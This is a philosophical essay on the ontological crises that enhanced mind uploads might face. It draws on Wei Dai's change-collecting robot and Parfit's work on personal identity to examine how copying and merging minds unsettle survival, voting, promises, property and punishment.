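# Ontological crises in enhanced uploads: when new understanding undermines the concepts that values use

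## What an ontological crisis is and why an enhanced upload would face one

An ontological crisis is the state of an agent whose values concern things it no longer believes in. A mind's ontology is the set of kinds of things in its model of the world. For most people, this includes cups, weather, friends, pains and promises, and nearly everything they care about. Someone who wants their sister to be happy has a value about a person and a feeling. If they came to believe that the world contains neither persons nor feelings, only some other kind of thing, it would be unclear what was left for them to want. The term comes from a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc about artificial agents, but people can have ontological crises too. The people most at risk would be uploads who had enhanced their own minds.

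An upload is a human mind running on a computer as a detailed emulation of a particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "emulation" more strictly than "simulation", reserving it for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on one person's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

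An upload also has to be a model of a particular individual's brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated insect body guided by a model of a fruit fly's brain. The company's chief executive had seemed to confirm on social media that this was an uploaded fly. The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on how to validate brain emulations, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a model without an individual's memories or synaptic strengths is generic and not an upload.

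Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The newest map, which Live Science reported in *New map of a male fly central nervous system* in September 2026, covers the more than 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the emulation report, thinks it likely that a human brain will run on a computer within a few decades, though not within a few years.

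An enhanced upload is one that has raised its own intelligence or edited its own mind. None exist to observe, so the case that they would face ontological crises rests on argument and on analogies with people and very simple machines.

### The change-collecting robot

The simplest of those machines is an imaginary robot that Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on moral philosophy, described in 2012. It finds and collects spare change around its owner's house. In its model of the world, everyday objects are the smallest things and follow something like high-school physics, while people and pets follow a rudimentary psychology. The robot's goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how good that state is. This works well until a prankster "upgrades" the robot's world model to modern particle physics. The utility function is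 written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, so when it receives something else it returns an error, and the robot's controlling program crashes.

In symbols, the robot had a function *U* from a set *S* of household states to the real numbers. After the prank, its model produces states from a different set, *T*, whose members list particles and their positions. For a state *t* in *T*, *U(t)* is undefined. To start working again, the robot needs a translation, which is any way of restating an old value in terms of a new ontology. One possible translation is a function *f* that maps each state in *T* to a state in *S*, so that the robot can score *t* by *U(f(t))*.

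The coins are under the sofa the whole time, and the prankster's physics may well be correct, but the robot has no reason to pick one *f* over another. Many functions would assign the ordinary living-room arrangement of particles to "coin under sofa", but they would classify a half-melted coin or a convincing hologram of one differently. Neither *U* nor the new physics determines which function is right.

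Crashing is fairly benign. If the robot had instead kept its old function and given every unfamiliar state the same score, it would have no reason to prefer one believable future to another. Its choices would depend entirely on the small probability it still gave to the old physics, so it would choose actions for their effects in worlds that almost certainly aren't real.

Dai allowed that humans have utility functions only roughly, if at all, but claimed that human values still have the robot's weakness. The models people use from day to day treat three sorts of thing as basic: Self, Other People, and various kinds of Dumb Matter. Physicists have found no such division at the fundamental level. Everyday thought treats a person's pain, for instance, more or less as a tag attached to a person-shaped object, and human values use it in that form, though no such tag exists in nature. Similarly,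 a human can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. To be selfish, an agent that modelled the world as particles would first need a detailed description of which particles, in which arrangement, it was.

This claim comes from reflection and nobody has tested it experimentally, but it fits a plausible account of where values come from. People evolved built-in ways of representing things, such as grasping another person's mood by partly re-enacting it, and desires that respond to those representations. A mental picture of a cloud of atoms triggers none of these desires, even when the atoms make up one's own child. That may be why some people feel that nothing matters when they think that there is "really" nothing but atoms and empty space.

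### How people avoid the crisis

Most people who accept modern physics are all right. According to Dai, this is because they never go through the upgrade that the prankster performed on the robot. They keep the everyday model, with their values defined over it, and add patches, which are rules of thumb for using physics in limited circumstances where the everyday model would predict badly. Someone with a headache may know that aspirin blocks an enzyme, and may use that knowledge to decide when to take the next tablet. But the headache is still a headache in their model, so they never have to say which movements of which molecules are the bad part.

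Dai rightly thought this rather clever, because it lets people have the benefits of physics while leaving open the questions they can't answer about what arrangement of matter constitutes a pain or a self. One speculative explanation for why adults in particular add heuristics instead of rebuilding their values is that a child's preferences and ontology develop together and then both slow down. By middle age, adopting a new heuristic would then be much easier than revising one's values, while the next generation would grow up with the new ontology and acquire values that fit it. If so, societies adapt to large ontological changes partly because new generations replace old ones, which would not help an upload that does not age.

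Patching should also fail, Dai argued, in a future with unfamiliar mind designs, enormous numbers of copies, or group minds without clear boundaries.

### What an enhanced upload loses

Patching depends on ordinary, easily overlooked facts about human beings. People can't see how their own minds work, and each of them is exactly one person. They think in human concepts, and their feelings mostly stay the same whatever they come to believe. All of these facts could stop being true of an upload that enhances itself.

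An upload's mind would first stop being opaque to itself. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded a whole brain, defined as at least 95% of its neurons, at single-neuron resolution in any animal. An upload would have such a recording of itself because the computer running it has to store every variable, so it could look up what happens when it is in pain.

The model behind the virtual fly gives a crude idea of what such a search would find. Eon Systems started from about 140,000 simplified neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. A guess at each neuron's transmitter chemical determines whether its connections excite or inhibit other neurons. Activity in the motor neuron MN9 stands for feeding, but no part of the model is the wish for sugar. This is weak evidence about real flies, because the company says its model largely leaves out hunger and other internal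 states. A faithful emulation would have to include whatever makes a fly hungry, but it would do so as unlabeled activity across many cells, and somebody would still have to decide which of that activity to count as hunger.

Seeing how its mind works isn't enough to cause an upload a crisis. Neuroscientists know a good deal about pain pathways and still comfort their children in the usual way. An upload could also carry on as usual, consulting its source code only when something broke.

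Copying is harder to cope with because it raises practical questions that can't be answered using the everyday model. That model has one place for Self, but once an upload has a duplicate, two minds have an equal claim to that place. The upload must still decide whose future to save for and whether the two minds get one vote or two. Patches from physics don't help, because they fix predictions and no prediction is missing here. The upload may know precisely what each copy will do and feel and still not know which of them its concern for itself was about. Merging raises the same difficulty about Other People, since two friends who have combined into one mind are no longer two objects in the model, and perhaps not quite one either.

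Humans think mostly with an everyday model of the world and use physics only occasionally. A much more intelligent mind might find a model of minds, including its own, that predicts better than our model of persons and feelings and has no concepts that correspond to ours. The old model would then be slower and less accurate, and the upload's only reason to keep running it would be that its values depend on the old concepts. How likely this is depends on whether better models of minds use such unfamiliar concepts, and nobody knows whether they do. Engineers who understand atoms still think in terms of wings when they design an aeroplane, because "wing" is a good summary of what the atoms are doing. "Person" may also be a good summary, however intelligent the mind using it.

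The last protection is that human feelings tend to persist when beliefs change. A philosopher who concludes that selves do not exist will still flinch from a car and miss an absent friend, and these feelings will keep guiding behaviour sensibly until the theory improves or the philosopher forgets about it. An upload that can edit its own mind could adjust such feelings, so it would need a reason to leave them alone. It would naturally look for that reason in its own values, but those values are already in question.

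### Ways a concept can fail

New knowledge can undermine a concept in several ways, and they are not equally bad for the values that depend on it.

The mildest kind is reduction, the discovery that a thing is real but made of parts. The standard example is heat, which turned out to be the motion of particles but still warms a room. One might hope that every crisis is of this kind. If everything real is built out of physics and logic, then any value about real things can be restated in those terms, and the upload only has to find the restatement.

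However, nobody has carried out such a restatement in full, even for apples. It would have to settle whether a marble carving of an apple, or an apple in virtual reality, counts as an apple. In the kitchen, it doesn't matter what we call these things. We can't treat "pain" the same way, because how much a thing matters depends on whether it is pain.

Splitting is the discovery that one concept covered several different things. Jade, for example, turned out to be two minerals. An example that involves values is the concept of a person. When people thought of persons as indivisible wholes, "Is a chimpanzee a person?" seemed to have a yes-or-no answer. They then learned that human minds are made of cognitive parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees can plan towards a goal and show empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no recursive language (the kind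 that nests one clause inside another).

Even if everybody agrees on all of that, the question of how much to care about chimpanzees is still open. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of neural parts answers it, perhaps without noticing, for chimpanzees and for every other creature that has only some of the parts. An agent that wanted as much diamond as possible would face the same problem if it learned that some carbon atoms have two extra neutrons. These atoms bond like ordinary carbon, and the agent can't use chemistry to decide whether they count as the carbon it wanted. Enhanced uploads would meet far more of these cases than we do, since they could build minds with any selection of human neural parts.

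Elimination is the discovery that a concept refers to nothing real. Chemists once explained heat by a weightless "caloric fluid" that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, but there is no such fluid. Anyone who had valued caloric for its own sake would have been left valuing something that doesn't exist. The same physics explained heat and eliminated caloric, so the line between reduction and elimination can be thin. It depends on how much of the old description survives.

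Sometimes people can't agree whether a concept has been reduced or eliminated. Faced with evidence that humans are physical systems, some people deny the evidence to keep free will, some revise the concept so that physical systems can have it, and others conclude that it never existed. They may all accept the same neuroscience, or nearly the same. An upload that asked whether its beliefs and desires had been reduced or eliminated might find that no further experiment could settle the question.

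A concept can also fail because it presupposes something false. "The one who is me" presupposes that there is exactly one, but after copying there are two candidates. This is not elimination, because both candidates are real. It needn't be splitting either, because the two may be alike in every respect, with nothing in their make-up that gives a reason to value them differently. Similarly, if a will leaves the house to "my nephew" and a second nephew turns up, the will doesn't determine which one inherits, even if the lawyers know everything about both.

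These cases differ from both ordinary changes of belief and value drift. In an ontological crisis, an agent may care exactly as much as before and be better informed, but not know what its values apply to. In an ordinary change of belief, its values still apply. When the robot learns that the coins are in the kitchen and not under the sofa, it moves from one state in *S* to another, and *U* can still score the new state, so the robot only has to change its plans. Value drift is a change in what an agent values that its earlier self would not have endorsed. An upload that slowly stops caring about its friends has drifted, even if its picture of the world has stayed the same.

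An ontological crisis and value drift can be hard to separate in practice. An upload has to choose some way to translate its old values into its new concepts, and a poor choice would amount to drift. Because the old values were formed without the new cases in mind, there may be no clear test for telling a faithful translation from a convenient one.

### Whether there is a crisis at all

The most natural objection is that people often change their ontologies without changing their values. Physics students learn quantum mechanics, which is a much bigger change than learning that tables are mostly empty space. On one common reading, the fundamental theory describes many histories rather than one, each with its own weight, and the weights don't follow the ordinary rules of probability. Yet the students keep the same taste in music and the same girlfriends and boyfriends. If a shift that large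 leaves values unchanged, it is hard to see why shifts of ontology should be what disturbs them. The objector can add that if very intelligent minds turn out to have strange values, their intelligence may be the direct cause and the new ontology only a side effect.

The reply is that the students have only patched their model of the world. They use quantum mechanics for problem sets and the everyday model for each other, so the part of the model that their values depend on has not changed. This is a good reply, but if everyone who stays calm counts as having only patched, no number of calm people could be evidence against the theory. The reply therefore needs support from cases where patching visibly fails.

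In a few cases, people already have to say which physical systems contain the thing they care about. They disagree about when a fetus begins to feel pain of the kind that matters morally, and about which animals feel it, and more biology doesn't seem to resolve these disagreements. A sceptic can rightly answer that moral weight increases by degrees and that hardly anyone worries about the exact amounts, but this is because people today seldom need to know them. An upload deciding how many of its half-finished copies it may delete would need to know.

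A subtler objection is that values never lose their connection to the world. The world acts on a person's senses and brain to produce the everyday model, and the everyday model produces a verdict. Together, these two processes form a rule that runs from the world to a verdict, whatever the world is made of. In the robot's terms, the machinery of perception already contained the missing function *f*, and new physics only reveals how that machinery works. The crisis people experience comes later, when they look at the machinery, dislike some of what it does, and aren't sure how to improve it.

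This seems right about familiar situations, and it explains why people still love their dogs after learning a new theory of matter. It helps less with situations that human perception never had to classify. The machinery might classify a merged mind as one person, as two, or as whichever number the mind's chosen avatar suggested, and it is hard to see why any of these answers should be authoritative. An enhanced upload could also alter the machinery, and would then have to decide which version counts.

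People who think that humans can survive a real ontological crisis usually cite loss of faith in God. A believer's aims may all depend on a divine plan, and someone who loses that belief has to rebuild them. Dai doubted that this is a severe ontological crisis, or even one at all. A world of Gods, Self, Other People and Dumb Matter differs from a world of Self, Other People and Dumb Matter only in the number of gods, and both are very different from a world of particles.

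Deleting God would remove all the values of someone who puts God's wishes above every other consideration, or who derives every duty from the duty to obey God, but probably not many people's values have this structure, whatever they profess. Believers break what they take to be God's commands fairly often, and those who lose their faith mostly go on loving their families and keeping their word, which suggests that these other concerns already guided much of their behavior. A former believer still has the concepts of Self and Other People. An enhanced upload in the crisis Dai had in mind would have lost those too, and Dai was willing to consider that no acceptable translation would then exist.

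## Personal identity: what survival, fairness and promises become when a person can be copied

People care about their own futures in a way they care about nobody else's. They save for their old age, dread their own pain more than a stranger's, and hope not to die. All of this seems to depend on there being a fact about which future person, if any, will be them, and an upload that can copy itself could no longer count on there being such a fact.

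Philosophers had worked through most of this problem, using thought experiments about surgery, before many people took uploading seriously. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that personal identity involves less than we think, and that it isn't what we have reason to care about. He called the first claim reductionism, the view that there is nothing more to being a person than having a brain and a body and living through a connected series of physical and mental events. Most of us already think of nations this way. France exists, but only because its citizens live together in certain ways on its territory, and we don't think France could disappear while all of that stayed the same.

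The rival view is that each person is something separate from their brain and body, such as a soul, which either continues to exist or doesn't. Parfit accepted that this view could have been true. If brain damage had always either left people unchanged or turned them into somebody completely different, that would have been some evidence for it. But memory and character depend on the brain, and a person can keep or lose them to any degree.

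Parfit imagined a range of operations. At one end, surgeons replace a few of a patient's cells, and the patient wakes up with a few of Greta Garbo's memories. At the other, they destroy the patient and build a replica of Garbo. The patient survives the first operation but not the last. Anyone who thinks survival is all or nothing must believe that, somewhere in between, replacing a few more cells determines whether the patient survives, although no evidence could show where. Parfit thought it more plausible that in the middle cases the question "Will I survive?" has no answer, even for someone who knows everything that will happen.

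### The division case

In the case Parfit called My Division, surgeons divide a patient's brain and transplant each half into the body of one of the patient's two brothers. Both people who wake up have the patient's memories, character and intentions. Nobody can do this, but people have survived with half of their brain destroyed, so successfully transplanting just one half would presumably save the patient's life.

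Four things might have happened to the patient, and all of them are hard to believe. The patient may have died, but then a second success has turned the first into a failure. The patient may be the first of the two people, or the second, but the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make it one rather than the other. Or the patient may be both, but then, by the logic of identity, the two are the same person as each other. Yet they could live at opposite ends of the Earth, meet years later, and play tennis without recognising each other. Calling them one person would badly distort our concept of a person.

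Parfit concluded that the patient is best described as neither of the two resulting people. He gave up the claim that identity is what matters, because it would make division about as bad as death. If one transplant had failed, the patient would have survived as the person with the other half of the brain. The patient's relation to that person is the same when both transplants succeed, so it can't lack anything that matters in survival.

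Parfit wrote this as a formula, PI = R + U. PI is personal identity, R is a psychological relation that I define below in Parfit's terms, and U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between one person now and only one person later.

Whether U holds can depend on events that have nothing to do with the person. Suppose a machine on Earth scans a traveller, destroys the traveller's body and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. If technicians on Io, a moon of Jupiter, later build a second replica from the same data, U fails. The traveller ceases to exist at that moment, though nobody on Mars notices any change. U seems far too trivial to account for the importance of survival, so most of that importance must lie in R.

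U might still matter a little. If the patient's main ambition is to write a certain book, both successors will want to write it. A partner who loves both can't give each of them undivided attention. But a patient torn between becoming a novelist and becoming a philosopher could do both. Parfit thought that these effects might make division slightly better or slightly worse than ordinary survival, but not nearly as bad as death.

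### What relation R is

Parfit defined relation R as psychological connectedness and/or psychological continuity, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, a desire or a trait. It comes in degrees, and it counts as strong if at least half as many connections hold over a day as hold over any day in almost anyone's actual life. A person *x* is continuous with a later person *y* if there is a chain of people or stages from *x* to *y* in which each is strongly connected to the next.

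A woman of sixty may remember almost nothing of being ten, and so be only weakly connected to the child she was, but an unbroken chain of strong connections from one day to the next links the two. Identity requires this chain because strong connectedness isn't transitive, as identity must be.

The "right kind of cause" matters a lot to an upload, whose early memories come from a scan rather than from a brain that is still there. Parfit held that any cause would do. If an artificial eye reliably gave a blind person the visual experiences of a natural eye, people might argue about whether to call this seeing, but it would be just as good as seeing.

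An old objection is that memory can't explain personal identity, because people can remember only their own experiences, so the concept of memory already presupposes identity. Parfit answered with the wider concept of quasi-memory, an apparent memory that depends in the right way on an experience that *someone* had. In one of his examples, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and Jane seems to remember lightning striking a church tower in Venice, although she has never been to Italy. Uploads might swap memories like this all the time, and would then have to check whose they were.

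Continuity can also last after connectedness is lost. Parfit imagined people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do, beginning with a woman called Eve. The fiftieth person down the tree is continuous with Eve but may have none of her distinctive memories or traits. An upload that enhanced itself in many small steps could end up related to its human original in much the same way, even if it never copied itself. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives even a complete change of cognitive architecture if it happens one component at a time, with reasonable continuity at each stage. Parfit would have agreed that something important survives, but he thought that connectedness matters too, and few people would be content to lose every memory, love and ambition even if they lost them gradually.

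However, losing connections isn't always bad. Parfit would have welcomed hypnosis that removed laziness, a fear of flying and an addiction to nicotine. How much someone values a future self therefore depends both on how closely connected they are to it and on what they think of its qualities. An enhanced upload would have to judge those qualities using values that the enhancement might have changed.

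### Copying as a routine event

Dividing a human would require drastic surgery, but an upload would only need to run a saved file twice. It might do this to work on two jobs at once, or because a backup was started after a hardware failure that turned out not to have destroyed the first copy.

Chalmers considered a case in which a machine makes a digital copy of Dave by scanning his brain without harming it. There are then two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's possessions and friends, but this judgment depends on the fact that only BioDave has the original brain. If DigiDave then copies itself, there may be no such difference between the two resulting files. They can match bit for bit, and if the computer has moved both to new storage, neither is in the original location.

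*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (September 2026) includes a proof that the two descendants of a copied system are distinct bearers of a mind, if they are bearers at all, even when they begin with identical information. The result follows quickly because the paper's definitions already tie each bearer to a physical lineage. Anyone who thinks that a mind is a pattern of information will reject those definitions, so the proof does little to settle the disagreement.

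Another response is to deny that exact copies are possible. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) argues that arguments from division and teletransportation fail because the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out exact copies of a system. If minds depend on quantum states, there is reason to doubt that a scan could capture one. But this argument would not help an upload that already exists as ordinary digital data, which computers can copy exactly.

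### Translating "I want to survive"

Suppose an upload will copy itself on Monday night. Both copies will run on Tuesday until the operator deletes one of them that evening. The upload wants to survive and has to work out what this implies about the plan.

On a biological account, a person survives only if their brain or organism does. An upload has neither, so on this account it is not the human it remembers being, who either died or is still alive elsewhere. The upload could instead treat its computer as its body. If it were copied, it would then survive as whichever copy stayed on the original machine, and should care very much which copy the operator deletes. But it would also have to regard a routine transfer to a newer server as death, and I doubt many uploads would accept that for long.

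Most psychological accounts of identity include a clause against branching, so a person survives as a later one only if nobody else has an equal claim to be that person. Under this clause, the upload ceases to exist when the second copy starts to run, and deleting a copy on Tuesday evening can't bring it back. The upload would have survived if the operator had erased the second file on Monday night without running it. The wish to survive thus becomes a wish that nobody runs a certain file, possibly on a server the upload has never heard of, which is the same problem as in the case of the replica on Io.

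Parfit's own translation drops the clause. The upload should want someone to exist on Wednesday to whom it is R-related. Someone will, so on Monday the upload has little to fear. On Tuesday evening, the copy that faces deletion may feel differently. Parfit described a similar case, in which a scanner makes a replica of a traveller on Mars but damages the traveller's heart, leaving the traveller a few days to live. Over a video link, the replica promises to look after the traveller's family and finish the traveller's book, but this consoles the traveller less than one might hope. Parfit still argued that dying in this way is about as good as ordinary survival.

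This is harder to accept than the claim about division. R runs forward from Monday's upload to each copy, but not from one copy to the other. Connecting the copies requires going back to Monday and then forward again, and continuity isn't transitive when it changes direction in time, a point Parfit (1993) used in answering a critic. The doomed copy can look forward to someone who shares everything with it except Tuesday. Being deleted is then a bit like taking a sedative that erases a day's memories, which few people would call death. If the copies had spent twenty years apart, deleting one would be much more like killing a twin.

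On Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided that it is close enough. Chalmers notes that this implies DigiDave is Dave if the scan destroys Dave's brain, but not if the brain survives. If an upload were replaced by two identical copies, they would tie, and on Nozick's view neither would be the original. The upload could therefore save its life by damaging a few of one copy's memories, so that the other copy was closer. It is hard to believe that this would secure anything important.

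A fourth account treats a person as a pattern that can have many instances. Jonah Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021) compares uploading to faxing. A fax machine sends instructions for marking another sheet of paper, so only the text gets through. Similarly, a mind could survive uploading only if it were like a novel, which survives as long as any copy does, and not like a painting, which a fire can destroy however many reproductions exist. Goldwater takes no position on whether minds are like novels. If they are, there is no difference between original and copy, and the deletion on Tuesday evening removes one instance of a person who continues to exist.

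Unlike a novel, though, a mind changes every day. By Tuesday evening the two copies have different memories. If any difference makes a different pattern, nobody survives even an ordinary day, copied or not. To avoid this, the theory needs a rule about which differences to allow. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research proposal about AI imitations of people's personalities, suggests that the best clone diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself. A similar standard might work for uploads, but it judges a copy by how it develops, which brings the pattern account close to relation R.

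Finally, the upload may decide that there is no self. In *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, Andrew Brenner (2024) considers this view alongside others on which an uploaded person would be a soul, a computer, a pattern or a simulated object, and he finds problems with all of them. On the no-self view, the concept behind "I want to survive" is eliminated, since there was never anyone to survive. The upload could still want some of what survival used to bring, such as finished work and happy friends, and would mind the deletion only if it got in the way of these. Psychologists have studied whether people who deny the self fear death less.

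Brenner also doubts that copying mental states could move anyone into a computer, whatever persons are. Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the view that we could survive the gradual replacement of our brains but not scanning and copying. Chalmers considers replacing 1% of a brain with silicon each month for 100 months, and finds it very plausible that the person survives, because it is hard to see how any one step could kill them. He then argues that doing it faster, and eventually instantly, should make no difference, though he isn't certain of this last step. Goldwater objects that replacing a thing's parts in place isn't uploading, just as patching a sheet of paper isn't faxing it.

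Philosophers are divided on these questions. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view of identity, 17% a biological view and 12% a view on which identity is a further fact. On teletransportation with new matter, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. More evidence about how uploads behave is unlikely to settle the matter. Of the five translations, relation R looks best for an upload, mainly because it doesn't make survival depend on trivial facts about other files.

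### One upload, 91 votes

A commenter on Dai's post about ontological crises pointed out that uploading would cause many of them. People who value equality want to give everyone's views the same weight, but it isn't clear how to do this when somebody can make huge numbers of copies of themselves. The commenter thought that many of our values depend on the assumption that nobody can divide, copy or merge a mind, and would be very hard to translate without it.

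Suppose ten uploads run their shared server by majority vote, and one of them makes 90 copies of itself. The copier and its copies hold 91 of 100 votes if every mind has a vote, but 1 of 10 if only the originals do. If every mind has a vote, nine copies would have been enough for a majority, with 10 votes out of 19.

Counting minds invites abuse, because an upload could make its copies the night before an election and delete them the morning after. Counting originals avoids this but looks worse as time passes. After twenty years, the 91 may have different friends, jobs and political opinions, yet each would still have one ninety-first of a vote.

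One compromise would give copies more voting weight as they diverge. Let *d* measure how far they have diverged, from 0 for exact copies to 1 for complete strangers, and let each copy's vote rise linearly from 1/91 to 1 as *d* increases. Together the 91 copies have 1 + 90*d* votes, and the other nine uploads have 9. The copies win by 10 votes to 9 when *d* is only 0.1, so the compromise would delay a takeover but do little to prevent it.

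A fair rule is hard to find because equal voting serves several purposes. It gives equal weight to everyone who will have to live with the result, and a bad decision can make each of 91 minds suffer. It also pools independent opinions, but fresh copies add almost nothing to the pool because they tend to make the same mistakes. Finally, it stops any one party from taking control, and for that purpose it seems better to count originals. Nobody had to choose between these purposes while each person had exactly one mind. Now the value of an equal vote has split, and the upload must decide how much it cares about each part.

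Researchers who try to estimate how many digital minds there will be also face the problem of what counts as one mind. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, limited its questions to minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, and its designers considered whether also to stipulate what makes something one digital mind rather than two. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) defines digital minds by observable traits, on the grounds that it is easier to tell which systems appear to matter morally than which ones do. Traits may help to decide whether a system is a mind, but two exact copies have the same traits, so another rule must determine whether to count them once or twice. If uploads could vote, an operator who runs one upload on three machines in lockstep to guard against faults would need such a rule to know whether it gets one vote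 or three.

### Promises, property and punishment

Votes need a count of persons. Other values need to track a person over time, and copying causes trouble for these in different ways.

How copying affects a promise depends on what was promised. If an upload owes a friend £100 and then makes 90 copies, the friend is still owed £100, not £9,100, and any of the 91 can pay. If the upload promised to keep a secret, all 91 must keep it. Parfit noticed that people could settle some of these questions in advance by promising to help "you, and all of your later selves". It is less clear that people can bind their own later selves, since one might say that people can commit only themselves.

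An upload about to divide could make plans for its successors. Parfit called such plans quasi-intentions. The upload could quasi-intend that one successor will travel the world and the other will stay at home, and both will inherit the plan. But if one successor has to do an unpleasant duty while the other has fun, the first may well ask why it should be the one, because like the other it remembers agreeing to the arrangement but not to taking the worse role.

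The same complaint arises about compensation. We usually think that a benefit can make up for a burden only if both go to the same person. Suppose an upload copies itself every morning, leaves the copy to do eight hours of dull work, then deletes it in the evening and keeps the wages. If the upload and its copy are one person, that person is paid for a hard day's work, but if they are two people, one does all the work and the other gets all the money. In the morning, Relation R supports treating them as one person, because both are equally close future selves of the upload that makes the plan. By the afternoon, the worker faces deletion, and the upload that will keep the wages is closely related to it but is not its future self.

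Property is easier in one respect, because the successors can divide it. But Chalmers' reason for letting BioDave keep Dave's things doesn't apply between two digital copies. Treating both as survivors also raises what Chalmers calls uncomfortable questions about whether they have the same rights. An equal split, though it seems fair, could let a thief claim half of an upload's savings by copying it and controlling the copy.

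Punishment is harder to divide among copies. If an upload commits a crime that deserves ten years in prison and then makes 90 copies, sentencing all 91 to ten years would mean 910 years of punishment for a single crime. Dividing the ten years among them would give each about forty days, so criminals could copy themselves to shorten their sentences. And if only the "original" is guilty, a criminal could make a copy that goes free while the original is punished.

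Parfit thought it defensible to claim that psychological continuity carries desert with it after division, or that nobody deserves punishment if there is no deep fact of identity. Parfit was more confident that desert weakens as psychological connectedness weakens. A ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that, at twenty, he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl may no longer deserve punishment, much as a minor accomplice deserves less than the main offender. For uploads, this would have the awkward result that a criminal could edit its character until it no longer deserved punishment. A court might reasonably reply that how someone changed matters too, and Parfit allowed that it might.

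### Merged minds

Merging minds raises the opposite problem from copying them. In the 2012 paper *Coalescing Minds*, Kaj Sotala describes a merger of two minds as a split-brain operation in reverse, and suggests that the borders of personal identity may in time become loose or even unnecessary. One way to merge minds would be through an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work with each other.

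Parfit had already imagined two people fusing into one. The new person would have quasi-memories of both lives. Compatible traits would coexist, so if one person planned to visit Venice and the other Padua, the new person would plan to visit both. Opposed traits of equal strength would cancel out. If a Socialist who loves Wagner fused with a Conservative who hates Wagner, the new person would neither love nor hate Wagner and would have no fixed party loyalty.

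When two people fuse into one, the new person can't be identical with both, so it is best to say that the new person is neither. As with division, this needn't be as bad as death, but in fusion survival is plainly a matter of degree. A socialist whose life was devoted to politics and Wagner would lose nearly everything, while somebody who disliked their own character might benefit. Parfit compared fusions to marriages, which can be great successes or disasters.

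A voting system could treat votes like shares, dividing them when minds divide and adding them together when minds merge. In the example, the total would stay at ten, and nobody could gain votes by copying and then merging again. But if the Socialist and the Conservative are among the ten, their votes cancel before they fuse. Afterwards, the floating voter they become has two votes and casts both the same way, which could decide an election. Giving the floating voter only one vote would avoid this, but it would penalise people for merging. Under either rule, equality between persons no longer settles what is fair, because the principle never had to cover persons who can merge.

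### How much should change

Parfit described two responses to reductionism. The Extreme Claim is that, if there is no deep fact of identity, people have no reason to be specially concerned about their own futures. The Moderate Claim is that relation R gives them such a reason. Parfit thought both claims were defensible and had found no argument that refuted either. Our special concern for our children, with whom we aren't identical, does little to refute the Extreme Claim, since an extremist can ask what justifies that concern too. The fact that nearly everyone feels special concern for themselves doesn't help refute it either, because evolution would have produced that feeling whether or not it was justified.

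An upload that accepted the Extreme Claim would have no translation of "I want to survive." If it accepted the Moderate Claim, it would have one, but only through a choice that the argument allowed and didn't require.

David Lewis, in "Survival and Identity" (1976), tried to avoid the choice by showing that R and identity always coincide. As Parfit explains the proposal, two persons, C1 and C2, exist from the start, so nobody turns into two people. They share a single stage, S, before the division and have separate stages, S1 and S2, afterwards, like two roads that run together for a while and then fork. On this view, the number of persons an upload is now depends on how many copies will be made later. An upload that was going to make 90 copies would already be 91 persons, and might claim 91 votes before making any of them.

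Parfit objected that the two relations still do not always coincide. Before the division, C1's present stage, S, is R-related to S2, which is a stage of C2 but not of C1. So the relation that matters connects C1 to somebody else's future. If the operator is going to delete C1 on Tuesday, C2's survival can comfort C1 only if something other than identity matters. Lewis later replied that the shared stage, S, can't have a wish on behalf of C1 alone. It can only wish "let us survive", and one survivor may be enough to satisfy that. An upload could reasonably wish this, but the wish is hard to distinguish from what Parfit recommended.

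Philosophers also dispute whether any of this should affect morality. Parfit thought that reductionism makes the boundaries between people less important, and so weakens objections to imposing burdens on some to benefit others. Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, strongly disagreed with the practical conclusions Parfit drew from reductionism. Bastian Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that relation R could be what matters for a person's concern about their own future without changing moral theory. If Steuwer is right, the worker copy can object to its treatment even if the upload that planned its day was prudent.

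Mark Johnston's "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves" (1997) gives the most conservative response. Johnston accepted that there are no souls or other "superlative" selves, but denied that ordinary concern for ourselves and our friends had ever depended on them. People didn't start caring about their futures because of a theory, so they needn't stop when the theory turns out to be false. Johnston also attacked the step from "identity consists in R and U" to "R is what matters". If value always belonged to the lower-level facts, and physics is right, it would belong in the end to the movements of particles. Those don't matter on their own, so nothing would matter. Johnston thought it more sensible to say that the particles matter because of what they make up.

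Parfit replied that the argument applies only when the higher-level fact is just another way of describing the lower-level ones, not to everything made of particles. Calling one of the two successors "me" adds nothing to what we know about them, but a pain is more than a way of talking about neurons. This answer seems right as far as it goes, though an upload that could read its own source code might wonder whether its pains were just another way of describing lower-level facts.

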